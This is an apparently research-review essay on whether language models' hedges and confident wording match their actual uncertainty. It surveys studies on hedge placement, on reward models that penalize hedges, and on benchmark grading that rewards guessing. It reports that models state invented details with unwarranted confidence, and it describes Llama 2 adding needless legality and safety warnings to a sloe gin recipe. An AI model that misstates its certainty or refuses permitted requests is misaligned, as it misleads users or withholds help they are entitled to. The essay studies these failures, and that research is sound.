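One objection to this research is that variation between samples may not reflect the model's own uncertainty. Ji and colleagues found that a correct answer can look unstable because the samples add different details, and that a model that always declines to answer looks perfectly consistent. Further training can also make a model's answers more uniform without adding knowledge. Yona and colleagues (2026) suggest that the base model is often a better guide to what a model knows.

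Other ways of estimating confidence can give very different results. Liu and colleagues compared several on PopQA, with models that they had asked to hedge when uncertain:

| Source of the confidence estimate | cMFG, GPT-4o-mini | cMFG, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between samples | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Probability of "true" when the model judges its own answer | 0.41 | 0.07 |
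| Percentage stated by the model | 0.36 | 0.15 |

The main experiments did not include the alternatives because early tests had shown that they agreed poorly with the wording. That choice is circular in a study of whether wording agrees with confidence, and it may make the published scores too favorable. The samples also came from beam search, which collects highly probable word sequences instead of drawing answers at random, so a rare answer could count as much as a common one.

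The main reply is that sampling is a usable proxy. It works with closed models, whose activations outsiders can't inspect, and users can understand what it measures, which is whether the model would give a conflicting answer if they asked again. It is also somewhat related to accuracy. Yona and colleagues cite a study in which a similar measure separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. Their 2024 framework also lets researchers substitute a better estimate of confidence if one becomes available.

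Sampling a model's answers repeatedly is a more convincing way to measure its uncertainty when the answers vary than when they agree. If a model names eleven different directors in twenty attempts and states each one as fact, its wording is misleading on any reasonable view of uncertainty. If it names the same director all twenty times, its uncertainty may be low, or training may have narrowed its range of answers. A hedge on that answer would count as unfaithful, even though it might reflect uncertainty that sampling can't detect.

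## Whether hedges in long answers fall on the uncertain claims

A long answer usually contains both correct and incorrect claims. Its overall hedging rate measures how cautious it sounds, but hedges help readers decide what to check only if they fall on the uncertain claims. Studies of long answers suggest that models hedge very few uncertain claims unless developers train them to, and that this training also makes them omit or hedge correct claims.

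### Hedge precision and hedge recall

Two rates describe how well an answer's hedges are placed:

- hedge precision = hedged claims that are wrong / all hedged claims
- hedge recall = wrong claims that have a hedge / all wrong claims

In the test of short answers by Sadi and colleagues, precision was 64% and recall about 25%. For a longer example, suppose an assistant writes this biography of an invented botanist:

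"I believe Ida Marsh was a botanist. She was Scottish and specialized in mosses. She was born in Perth on 14 March 1871, may have studied at Edinburgh and later taught in Leeds. She published a guide to the mosses of Skye in 1903 and died in 1942."

| Claim | Wording | Claim is |
|---|---|---|
| She was a botanist | Hedged | Right |
| She was Scottish | Plain | Right |
| She specialized in mosses | Plain | Right |
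| She was born in Perth | Plain | Right |
| She was born on 14 March 1871 | Plain | Wrong |
| She studied at Edinburgh | Hedged | Wrong |
| She taught in Leeds | Plain | Right |
| She published a guide to the mosses of Skye | Plain | Right |
| The guide appeared in 1903 | Plain | Wrong |
| She died in 1942 | Plain | Wrong |

One of the two hedged claims is wrong, so precision is 50%. One of the four wrong claims is hedged, so recall is 25%. If the assistant had moved "I believe" to the date of birth, precision would be 100% and recall 50%, but the hedging rate would still be 20%.

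Precision, the share of hedged claims that are wrong, is hard to interpret without the overall error rate. Four of the ten claims are wrong, so hedges placed at random would have a precision of 40% on average, and 50% is only slightly better. A precision of 100% is not always ideal either, because if "probably" means a 70% chance of being right, three in ten claims with that word should be wrong.

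The hedging in the biography fails in two common ways. "I believe" is attached to a safe claim, which leads the reader to check something that doesn't need it. The date of birth is invented but has no hedge, and the exact day probably makes it look as if it came from a record. The less precise "in the early 1870s" might have been true, and would have needed no hedge.

A third failure is a single caveat for the whole answer, such as "Some of these details may be inaccurate" at the end. If a researcher counts it as a hedge on all ten claims, recall rises to 100% and precision falls to 40%, which is the error rate. If it counts for none of them, the original figures stand. Either way, the reader can't tell which details are doubtful. A closing medical disclaimer has the same weakness.

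### Splitting an answer into claims

Many researchers use FActScore, a procedure from 2023. A language model first breaks the answer into atomic claims, which each contain one piece of information and make sense on their own. For example, "She was born in Perth on 14 March 1871" becomes "Ida Marsh was born in Perth" and "Ida Marsh was born on 14 March 1871". A program then looks for relevant passages in Wikipedia or on the web, and a language model judges whether they support each claim.

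Each step can introduce errors. Splitting an answer into claims might turn "may have studied at Edinburgh" into "studied at Edinburgh" and lose the hedge that the researcher wants to measure. If no source mentions Marsh's years in Leeds, the claim is unsupported but not necessarily false. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, warn that noise from splitting and checking can badly skew measures of uncertainty. Most methods for estimating a model's confidence also need adapting before they work on single claims, according to *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025).

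In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) avoid the splitting step by training models to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. They argue that sentences are easier for people to interpret and take less computation to process, and report that their method is 20 times faster than one based on repeated sampling. But a single score can't show that Marsh's birthplace is right and her birthday wrong when both are in the same sentence.

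In a radiology report, it matters which claim a hedge applies to. A radiologist may be sure that a patient's heart is enlarged but unsure whether there is pneumonia, and the referring doctor needs to know which finding is uncertain. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (Rabaey, Moon and colleagues, 2025) used 1,473 chest X-ray reports in which annotators had marked 14,049 findings, of which 2,066 (about 15%) were tentative. For each tentative finding, the researchers gave Google's Gemini the sentence and the finding, and asked for only the words that expressed doubt about that finding.

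The most common such word was "or" (373 times), followed by "likely" (239) and "may" (215). A general list of hedges would probably leave out "or", but in "atelectasis or pneumonia" it makes both diagnoses uncertain. Context also changes the strength of a phrase. In the paper's example, "probably pneumonia given patient history" conveys a different level of certainty from "probably pneumonia".

Rabaey and colleagues ranked 42 common phrases by having four language models compare pairs of example sentences and choose the one that sounded more certain. Six doctors judged 50 of the same pairs of phrases and agreed with the final ranking 78% of the time on average (range 66% to 86%). The study measures how certain radiologists sounded about each finding, but doesn't test whether the hedged findings were more often wrong.

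### The first attempts at training, in 2024

*LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, to express doubt about individual claims. GPT-4o split the models' own answers into claims, checked them, turned some of the wrong ones into expressions of uncertainty and reassembled the text. The models first learned to imitate these revised answers, then to prefer them to versions that expressed doubt about correct claims and left the errors in place.

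The results for Mistral on a set of 500 biographies show how the answers changed:

| Average per biography | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 17.7 | 12.3 |
| Wrong claims | 27.9 | 6.5 |
| Expressions of uncertainty | not reported | 6.3 |

The share of Mistral's unhedged claims that were correct rose from 39% to 65%. However, the number of wrong claims fell by 21, and only about six expressions of uncertainty replaced them. Most of the errors were therefore removed rather than hedged, and about five correct claims were also lost.

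Many of the new expressions of uncertainty also withheld a single detail. The training turned a wrong date of birth into "I am not sure when she was born", which leaves no date to check. Yang and colleagues therefore asked the model a short question about each such detail and counted the doubt as justified if the model answered wrongly. By this measure, which is close to hedge precision, 81% of Mistral's expressions of uncertainty in biographies were justified after training, compared with 77% when the untrained model was prompted to express uncertainty.

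The gain was larger on LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics, where the figure rose from 30% to 55%. About 86% of Mistral's original claims there were correct, so hedges placed at random would mostly have fallen on correct ones.

The paper doesn't report recall. If each justified expression of uncertainty in the biographies stands for one claim that would have been wrong, recall after training would be about 44%.

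Training also made the models' expressions of doubt more specific. With only a prompt, the models often wrote that they had no detailed information about a person's early life, which does not warn the reader that a date two sentences later is invented. After training, they were more likely to name the missing detail, such as the date of birth.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead defines a long answer as well calibrated if a reader who relies on it assigns accurate probabilities to the answers to related questions.

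They first sampled many paragraphs on the same topic from Llama 2 7B. Another model merged them into one, with a stated confidence for each claim that depended on how many samples contained it. Llama learned to write such paragraphs itself. In the next stage, a program acting as the reader used each paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers to a question, and Llama received this reward:

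reward = log(probability the reader gave to the correct answer)

A probability of 0.9 on the correct answer scores −0.11, 0.5 scores −0.69 and 0.1 scores −2.30. A paragraph that makes the reader confident in the wrong answer therefore scores far lower than one that leaves the reader undecided.

On trivia questions, Band and colleagues' trained model was better calibrated than versions trained only to be factually correct, and at least as accurate, with both human and simulated readers. They also tested it on writing 500 biographies, a task it hadn't been trained on. Claude 2 split the text into claims and converted hedges into probabilities, using a short list from a study of how people interpret such phrases. Accuracy and calibration both improved, but the researchers attribute part of the gain in accuracy to the model making less precise claims.

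In one of the paper's examples, the trained model wrote about Rory Byrne, a designer of Formula One cars, "I am uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland." Byrne is South African, so the model was right to hedge about his birthplace, although neither country it suggested is correct.

### Testing the same details in every model

A model can avoid errors in an open-ended biography by leaving out dates, which makes comparisons with other models unfair. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by specifying the details each answer must cover, such as a film's director, release date and running time. The test has about 4,000 such questions, on people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases.

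The researchers tested what a model knew by asking it about each detail separately five times, and classed a detail as unknown if all five answers were wrong. They then asked for the long answer with the instruction "You should express uncertainty for any aspect you are unsure about." The table shows six of the ten models. Its middle column is close to hedge precision and its last column is close to hedge recall, except that they count unknown details instead of wrong ones.

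| Model | Expressions of uncertainty that concerned unknown details | Unknown details marked as uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 13.8% | 6.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 29.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 40.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | 44.3% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 57.8% | 4.0% |

None of the ten models marked as uncertain more than 6% of the details it didn't know, even though the prompt included an instruction to mark them. Eight of the models marked slightly more of these details when asked about each one in a separate short question.

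The middle column is harder to interpret. The open models did better than the closed ones, although the paper's discussion also states the opposite. The figures may also understate how well the models hedge, because the test classed a detail as known if a model got it right just once in five tries. A model that gets a date right one time in five has good reason to hedge it, but the test would count that hedge as misplaced.

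After further training on long answers, Llama 3 8B marked 41% of unknown details as uncertain, up from 1%. But the share of known details that it stated correctly fell from 82% to 58%. Across known and unknown details, it handled 51.1% properly, compared with 50.7% before. Training on a mixture of short and long examples did slightly better, at 53.6%.

These models are all old, and newer ones may follow such an instruction better. I have not found a comparable test of hedges in long answers by models from late 2026.

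### Confidence scores for single claims

Some recent studies measure a model's confidence in each claim as a number, which gives an idea of how well it could place hedges.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained a model to list its claims and give each a confidence from 0 to 1. The system can then omit claims that score below a chosen threshold and show the scores of the rest in the final answer. In biographies, training raised the share of correct claims from 45.7% to 65.9%. But the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.124 to 0.189, and the AUROC for telling correct claims from incorrect ones fell from 0.69 to 0.68.

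The scores improved on FactBench, another set of questions, where the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.67 and the gap shrank from 0.162 to 0.136. But in about a third of pairs of one wrong and one right claim, the wrong claim would still score higher. If a model turned these scores into hedges, many would fall on correct claims.

Amit and colleagues avoided having to split answers into claims and fact-check them by using tasks with a single exact answer, such as multiplying matrices or predicting a program's output. They tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Within the same answer, many models' confidence separated correct items from incorrect ones with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7, often little better than chance (0.5). Confidence was more informative about whole lines, such as a row of a matrix, than about individual numbers.

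The study measures probabilities and stated confidence, not hedged prose, but its comparison within a single answer matters for hedges too. Suppose an assistant hedges every claim about obscure people and none about famous ones. Across many biographies, its hedges would tend to fall on wrong claims because it makes more mistakes about obscure people, but within any one biography they would not help the reader tell which claims are wrong. This is why Yona and colleagues define faithfulness for each assertion separately.

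### Hedges triggered by the model's own uncertainty

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, September 2026) tested what happens in dialogue when a model's uncertainty determines where the hedges go. The researchers used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 has to pick it from 24. They separately asked the model how likely each piece was to be the right one, and added a hedge to its message when the probabilities were spread widely enough.

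Of the 42 hedges added, 29 were on turns where the model had chosen the wrong piece, a precision of 69%. This is only slightly better than chance, because the model was wrong on about 64% of the turns, and 42 hedges placed at random would have hit about 27 wrong turns. On these turns, the model's stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level.

Newer models did only slightly better. The researchers calculated that if GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 each hedged whenever its uncertainty was above its own median, they would hedge 57% to 68% of their wrong choices, but also 41% to 48% of their correct ones.

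Similar-looking pieces help to explain the weak signal. Adding some to the board raised errors from 19% to 50% but barely changed the models' uncertainty. Often the model moved its highest probability to the wrong look-alike, with almost as much confidence as before. Something similar could happen in a biography if a model confuses two people with the same name.

Misplaced hedges also made people less likely to accept correct choices. People who saw the model's message with a description of its chosen piece accepted 87% of the correct choices that this rule would hedge, but only 49% when the message included the hedge.

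### Caveats lost in summaries

A summary should hedge the same claims that its source hedges. Suppose a paper concludes that a supplement "may have reduced migraines in this group of 40 women", and an assistant writes "The supplement reduces migraines." The summary omits both the hedge and the limit to 40 women, which turns a result about one group into a claim about everyone. Even if later trials prove that the supplement works, the summary misreports this paper.

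A summary can drop hedges that its source included. Fact-checking each claim would miss this error, so a researcher has to match the summary's claims with those in the source. If a summary includes five findings that the paper hedged and keeps the hedge on three, it has preserved 60% of the hedges it should have. Doubts that the summary adds and the source doesn't contain need a separate count.

Some caveats may be missing from the text an assistant receives, because publishers often keep full articles behind a paywall and the assistant may have only the abstract. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b rate how strongly papers stated their main result, on a scale from 1 to 10. The model separately rated the abstract, discussion and conclusion of about 14,000 articles from eight journals.

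In six of the eight fields, including healthcare, chemistry and electronics, claims were weakest in the discussion. In the humanities and social science journals, they were similar in strength across the three sections. In the six fields, an assistant that reads only the abstract will tend to see a firmer version of the result than the one in the discussion.

Thelwall wanted to know how a language model would interpret the text, so he didn't compare the ratings with human judgments. The model rated all three sections in one reply after reading the whole article, so what it had learned about how abstracts usually sound may have influenced the scores. The study also didn't test any summaries. It identifies a way caveats could disappear before an assistant starts writing, but doesn't measure how often assistants pass the firmer version on to users.

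## How training changes a model's tone

Several of the experiments above deliberately trained models to hedge. Ordinary training also changes tone, though it isn't designed to teach hedging. Base models from the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families used hedges more often than boosters, but after preference training they used boosters more often. This is probably partly because raters scored hedged answers slightly lower and reward models score them much lower. Grading that gives no credit for "I don't know" may also contribute.

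### Hedges in the training text

A base model imitates its training text, so its tone depends on how people use hedges and boosters in that text. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues counted four phrases in the Stack Exchange section of the Pile, a large public collection of training text. Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites.

| Phrases | Per million words in questions | Per million words in answers |
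|---|---|---|
| "It could be", "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |
| "I'm sure", "It must be" | 280 | 104 |

The two hedges were about four times as common as the two boosters in answers, but slightly less common in questions. A model that has learned this pattern would therefore tend to hedge when it continues a question with an answer.

Many of the boosters in questions do not express certainty about a fact. The researchers coded a sample by hand and found 34 uses of "I'm sure" in which writers admitted ignorance or signaled that they belonged to the group, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". In another 22, writers narrowed down a problem by listing what already worked. Of 100 examples of "100%", 44 contained a negation, and only three expressed complete certainty.

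Four phrases from Stack Exchange are a small sample of a model's training text. Stack Exchange answers are also unusual because strangers write them about problems they can't inspect, so they have good reason to write "maybe it's". The training text also includes encyclopedias and manuals, whose writers have less need to guess.

### Before and after preference training

Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared models at different stages of training, including three versions of GPT-3: a base model, one that OpenAI had also trained on instructions with good responses, and one that had gone through preference training as well. The first two wrote more hedges than boosters, but the version with preference training wrote more boosters than hedges.

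The LLaMA-2 base models also favored hedges. Their assistant versions generally favored boosters, though the smallest still used more hedges than boosters. The assistants had gone through both instruction training and preference training, so the comparison can't show which stage caused the change.

Most of the prompts asked the model to express how certain it was, so the comparison shows which kind of marker a model chooses when the prompt calls for one. In ordinary use, the main effect of preference training could be different, such as making models use fewer markers of any kind.

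### What raters chose

To find the source of the reversal, the researchers examined four public datasets of the kind developers use for preference training. Each entry pairs a text the rater chose with one the rater rejected. The datasets therefore contain equal numbers of chosen and rejected texts, so the last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

| Marker | Share of chosen texts containing it | Share of rejected texts containing it | How often a text with the marker was the chosen one |
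|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% | 47% |
| Booster | 2.72% | 2.95% | 48% |

Raters rejected texts with hedges or boosters slightly more often than they chose them. In direct comparisons, they chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than boosted ones. They also preferred plain texts to boosted ones by about 9%.

These differences are small, and hedging may not explain all of them. A writer who knows little about a topic will probably hedge more and write a worse answer. Raters who rejected the answer for its content would then appear to dislike its hedges. The counts do not control for accuracy, so they can't separate the effect of hedging from the effect of a worse answer.

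The researchers avoided this problem in a test of an open reward model trained on the same four datasets. They gave it questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with responses that contained only opening words, such as "I think it's", and no city, so the responses could be neither right nor wrong. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, boosted ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

The reward model scored plain openings much higher than those with markers, so an assistant trained with it would mostly learn to leave markers out. If a prompt required a marker, a booster would lower the assistant's score less than a hedge would. This may explain why preference-trained models wrote so many boosters in the stage comparison even though raters had shown no preference for them. The exact scores are less reliable because reward models are trained on full answers, and the texts scored here were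 fragments.

### How a small bias can grow

Raters' choices differed by a few percent, while the reward model's scores were far apart and the trained models reversed their balance of markers. The mathematics of preference training shows how a slight bias can become a strong habit. A reward model gives each answer a score *R*, and the usual training method treats the gap between two scores as a prediction of the rater's choice:

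P(rater chooses A over B) = σ(*R*(A) − *R*(B)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the matching loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(*R*(chosen) − *R*(rejected))

Suppose two answers are identical except that one begins with "I think", and raters choose the one without it 55% of the time.

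1. **The reward model learns a gap.** The loss is smallest when σ(gap) = 0.55, which gives a gap of ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20.
2. **The gap becomes a fixed price.** Although 45% of raters preferred the hedged answer, the reward model now takes 0.20 off every answer that begins with "I think".
3. **The assistant learns to avoid the price.** Training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. Dropping "I think" always gains 0.20 and costs nothing else, so if training continued long enough with no restraint, the hedge would disappear.

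Developers often add a restraint, in the form of a penalty for drifting away from the model's earlier behavior. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best achievable mix of answers satisfies

odds of a plain answer after training = odds before training × e^(gap / β)

For an assistant that starts by hedging half its answers, the formula gives these results:

| Penalty strength β | Hedged answers after training |
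|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 12% |
| 0.05 | 2% |
| No penalty | 0% |

When the penalty weight β is 1, the assistant hedges exactly as often as raters chose the hedged answer. With a weaker penalty, the assistant almost never hedges even if raters preferred the unhedged answer by only 55 to 45. Training usually stops before it reaches this optimum. Hedges can also survive if they raise the reward more than they lower it, for instance because raters like careful medical answers.

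The reward model may also amplify the bias before the assistant's training begins. If we put the average scores from the capital-city test into the same formula, a plain opening would beat a hedged one 99.7% of the time, whereas raters' actual choices were close to even. The odd fragments in the test probably explain some of the gap, but it still suggests that a reward model can learn a strong preference from a weak pattern in raters' choices.

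### Errors that raters miss

Tone can also influence which errors raters notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers assess 1,500 texts by five models, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They varied the tone with hidden instructions, such as to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or in an authoritative and persuasive style. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated overall quality, marked errors and rated assertiveness. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

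Crowdworkers missed many of the factual errors that the researchers found, with more missed in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. They thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than texts written without a special instruction, but the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they had fewer claims that could be wrong.

Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Good answers may sound more assertive, so this doesn't prove that a firm tone raises the score. The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. In an earlier part of the study, refusals lowered quality scores more than any other fault, so they may account for some of the correlation.

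That earlier part also found that factual errors affected quality scores much less than refusals did. A confident wrong answer may therefore still score well, because raters are less likely to notice the error and lower the score relatively little when they do.

Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that training on human preferences can make a model sound more assertive. They compared Llama 2 13B, trained on preferences with reinforcement learning, with Command 52B, trained on preference scores by another method. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2 sounded more assertive. But the two models also differ in size, data and developer, so the training method may not be the reason.

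Preference training can make a model both more reluctant to help and more assertive in the answers it does give. In one of their examples, someone asked how to make sloe gin. Command's reply included a recipe, while Llama 2's included warnings that this might be illegal or involve toxic ingredients, and advice against trying it without proper knowledge. Those warnings do little to convey doubt about any particular fact.

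### Reward models and stated confidence

Leng and colleagues also compared models before and after preference training, but asked them to state their confidence as a number from 0 to 10. They used a Llama 3 8B model and a Tulu 2 7B model, whose developers had used different preference training methods. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, the earlier versions gave a wide range of numbers, while the preference-trained versions mostly gave numbers near 10.

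The researchers then tested whether reward models favored high confidence scores. They took pairs of answers from a standard test and added a random confidence score to each. Reward models usually rated the same answer higher with a score of 7 to 10 than with a score of 0 to 3, whether the answer was good or bad. When the worse answer had a high score and the better one a low score, the reward models rated the worse answer higher far more often than before.

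Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. The first retrains the reward model on copies of the same answer with different confidence scores, so that it learns to favor high confidence on answers that raters chose and low confidence on answers that raters rejected. The second leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during training:

adjusted reward = *r* + 2 × (*r* − running average) × (confidence − 0.5)

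Here *r* is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 1.0. An answer that scores 1.5 receives a reward of 1.9 if the model states 0.9 confidence, but 1.2 if it states 0.2. For an answer that scores 0.5, the same two statements give 0.1 and 0.8. Stating high confidence now increases the reward only when the answer scores above the running average.

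Both corrections reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy. On grade-school math problems, for example, the first lowered Llama 3 8B's calibration error by 6.44 points compared with ordinary preference training and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. Neither correction needs an answer key, which makes them easier to apply, but both treat a good score from raters or a reward model as a sign that the answer is right. If an assertive wrong answer fooled the raters, the corrections would teach the model to state high confidence in it.

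### Reward models in 2026

The bias against hedges has outlasted the models in which researchers first noticed it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models in March 2026. Four were recent and near the top of a public ranking, and the fifth was the one from the capital-city test. The researchers compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...", and set out how a sensible reward model should rank the four possible combinations:

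right and direct ≥ right and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

All five reward models broke this order by scoring direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When only the right answer contained the hedge, their accuracy at picking it over the wrong one also fell by an average of 22.6%.

The correction relies on the same kind of direction that Ji and colleagues found inside assistants. Fein and colleagues computed one from a reward model's activations for hedged and direct answers and scaled it to length 1. They then removed this direction, **p**, from the activations **h** before the model computed its score:

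**h** corrected = **h** − (**p** · **h**) **p**

After the correction, the reward models scored direct answers higher on questions where they could already distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and hedged answers higher on questions where they couldn't. This is more useful than a general preference for hedging because it suggests that the reward models contained information about their own reliability that the bias had hidden. Their average accuracy on a broad test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

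The correction worked less reliably on stated confidence. The researchers tested it on answers labelled "low", "medium" or "high" confidence. It raised the correlation between one reward model's preferred label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. For a second model, the full correction lowered that correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while a half-strength correction left it almost unchanged. Developers would therefore have to tune the strength separately for each reward model.

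The study used one rather strong hedge and questions with definite answers. Fein and colleagues did not train an assistant with the original and corrected reward models, so their results don't show how much the bias would affect an assistant's wording.

### Is guessing to blame?

The strongest form of the argument against raters is that they alone explain confident errors. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that preference training naturally produces fabrication because it rewards the impression of reliability and is indifferent to truth. The essay is philosophical and has no measurements of its own. Its claim of indifference also goes too far, since factual errors slightly lowered quality scores in the study by Hosking and colleagues.

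Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame hallucination on the tests that developers use. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being correct earns *p* points on average, so even a wild guess scores better than abstaining. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure, so developers who select and train models for high scores will end up with models that guess.

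"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses the birthday of its first author, Adam Kalai, as an example. The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 to give the date only if it knew it. In three attempts, the model gave three different wrong dates.

A different scoring rule would change the incentive to guess. If a wrong answer lost one point, a guess with probability *p* of being right would earn *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, so guessing would raise the expected score only when *p* was above 0.5. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main tests similarly, because a few separate tests for hallucination would have too little influence.

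The argument better explains why models fail to abstain than why they fail to hedge. A grader who checks only the city gives "I think it's Dodoma" the same point as "It's Dodoma", so the grading neither rewards nor penalizes hedging. It does penalize vagueness. If the expected answer is a date, a model that answers "sometime in autumn" scores nothing, even if autumn is right.

The two explanations therefore predict different results if developers change one part of training at a time.

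| Change to training | If raters' taste is the main cause | If right-or-wrong grading is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Use no raters and reward only correct answers | Confidence should not rise | Guessing and confidence should rise |
| Keep the raters but remove the reward model's bias against hedges | Hedges should return | Guessing should continue |
| Keep the raters but deduct points for wrong answers | Hedges should stay rare | Abstentions should increase |

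The GPT-3 comparison fits the first explanation, because the balance of hedges and boosters changed at the stage that used raters. The comparison isn't decisive, since OpenAI may also have used test scores to choose which version to release. Both causes could easily operate at once, with raters discouraging hedges and tests discouraging abstentions.

### Adding calibration to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ran something close to the first experiment in the table. They started from a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, and trained it with reinforcement learning on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. No raters were involved. One version received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Another also had to state its confidence *q*, from 0 to 1, and received this reward:

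reward = *correct* − (*q* − *correct*)², where *correct* is 1 or 0

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states its confidence as *q*. The average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*². Its slope with respect to *q* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the reward is highest when the model states the true probability, *q* = *p*. The average reward is then *p*², which grows with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

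The second property depends on the penalty. A logarithmic penalty would also encourage honest confidence, but it could give a deliberately wrong answer a higher reward than a plausible one. An answer with an even chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a certainly wrong answer given with zero confidence would score 0.

| Version | Accuracy, training task | Calibration error, training task | Accuracy, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
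|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On new tasks, the right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse even though no raters were involved, which supports Kalai and colleagues. On the training task, calibration improved because accuracy rose to match the model's high confidence. If all the calibration error came from overconfidence, average stated confidence on new tasks would equal accuracy plus calibration error, or about 93% for the base model and nearly 100% after training. The base model was therefore already badly overconfident, and this training raised its average confidence by only a few points.

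The calibration reward removed nearly all the calibration error on the training task but lowered accuracy by about one point. It also halved the calibration error on new tasks, where the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.68. The version trained with the right-or-wrong reward scored 0.50 on those tasks, which is no better than chance.

This was one small model, and it stated its confidence as a number in a separate field. The reward doesn't depend on wording, so the model could write "The capital is Dar es Salaam" and put 0.3 in the field without being penalized for the flat assertion. To affect tone, developers would have to turn the number into a hedge, as Eikema and colleagues did with a fixed table, or reward the wording directly. The method also needs an answer key, so it can't be used for much of what people ask assistants about.

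### AI models as raters

Developers also use AI models as raters, and tone can affect their ratings too. The best evidence comes from peer review. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, October 2026) reports how six AI reviewers scored more confident and less confident versions of 504 machine-learning papers. Claude Opus 5 rewrote the papers in both styles, with instructions to keep the scientific content the same.

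All six models scored the confident version higher more often than they scored it lower. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored it higher on 40% of papers and lower on 6%, with ties on the rest. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 20% and 8%. Average scores differed by only 0.1 to 0.8 points out of 10, but the difference sometimes changed a decision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their less confident one.

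Hedges seem to account for most of this. The less confident versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, about nine times as many as the originals, while the number of boosters changed much less. In a follow-up with three of the reviewers, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three. Removing boosters clearly affected only Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores, and adding boosters to the hedged versions did not reliably raise scores. Human raters in the preference data had similarly marked hedges down without rewarding boosters.

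The reviewers may have had some reason to prefer the confident versions. In the paper's example, a framework "preserving" the content of a text becomes one "seeking to preserve" it, which leaves open whether the attempt worked. The less confident versions also scored lower on an automated check of factual consistency (0.895 against 0.965), and their score rose to 0.935 when the researchers left out the hedging and boosting phrases.

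In the same month, *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang et al., 2026) reported an apparently opposite result, that AI reviewers lower their scores when qualifications are removed from a text. The two findings may be compatible because the edits differed. The hedges in the first study mostly weakened verbs and claims throughout a paper, with words such as "appears" or "tend to". The qualifications in the second were often whole statements about what the results do not show. A reviewer could see the hedges as weakness but the qualifications as answers to objections.

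The reviewers' tasks also differed. Liao and colleagues showed reviewers single paragraphs and asked whether the claims in each matched its evidence, which favors narrow claims. Macharla Vasu and colleagues gave reviewers whole papers and general conference criteria. A full paper contains much more of the evidence, so adding "may" makes less difference. Removing qualifications also shortened the paragraphs, and scores fell further when more words were removed, so reviewers may have reacted partly to missing content.

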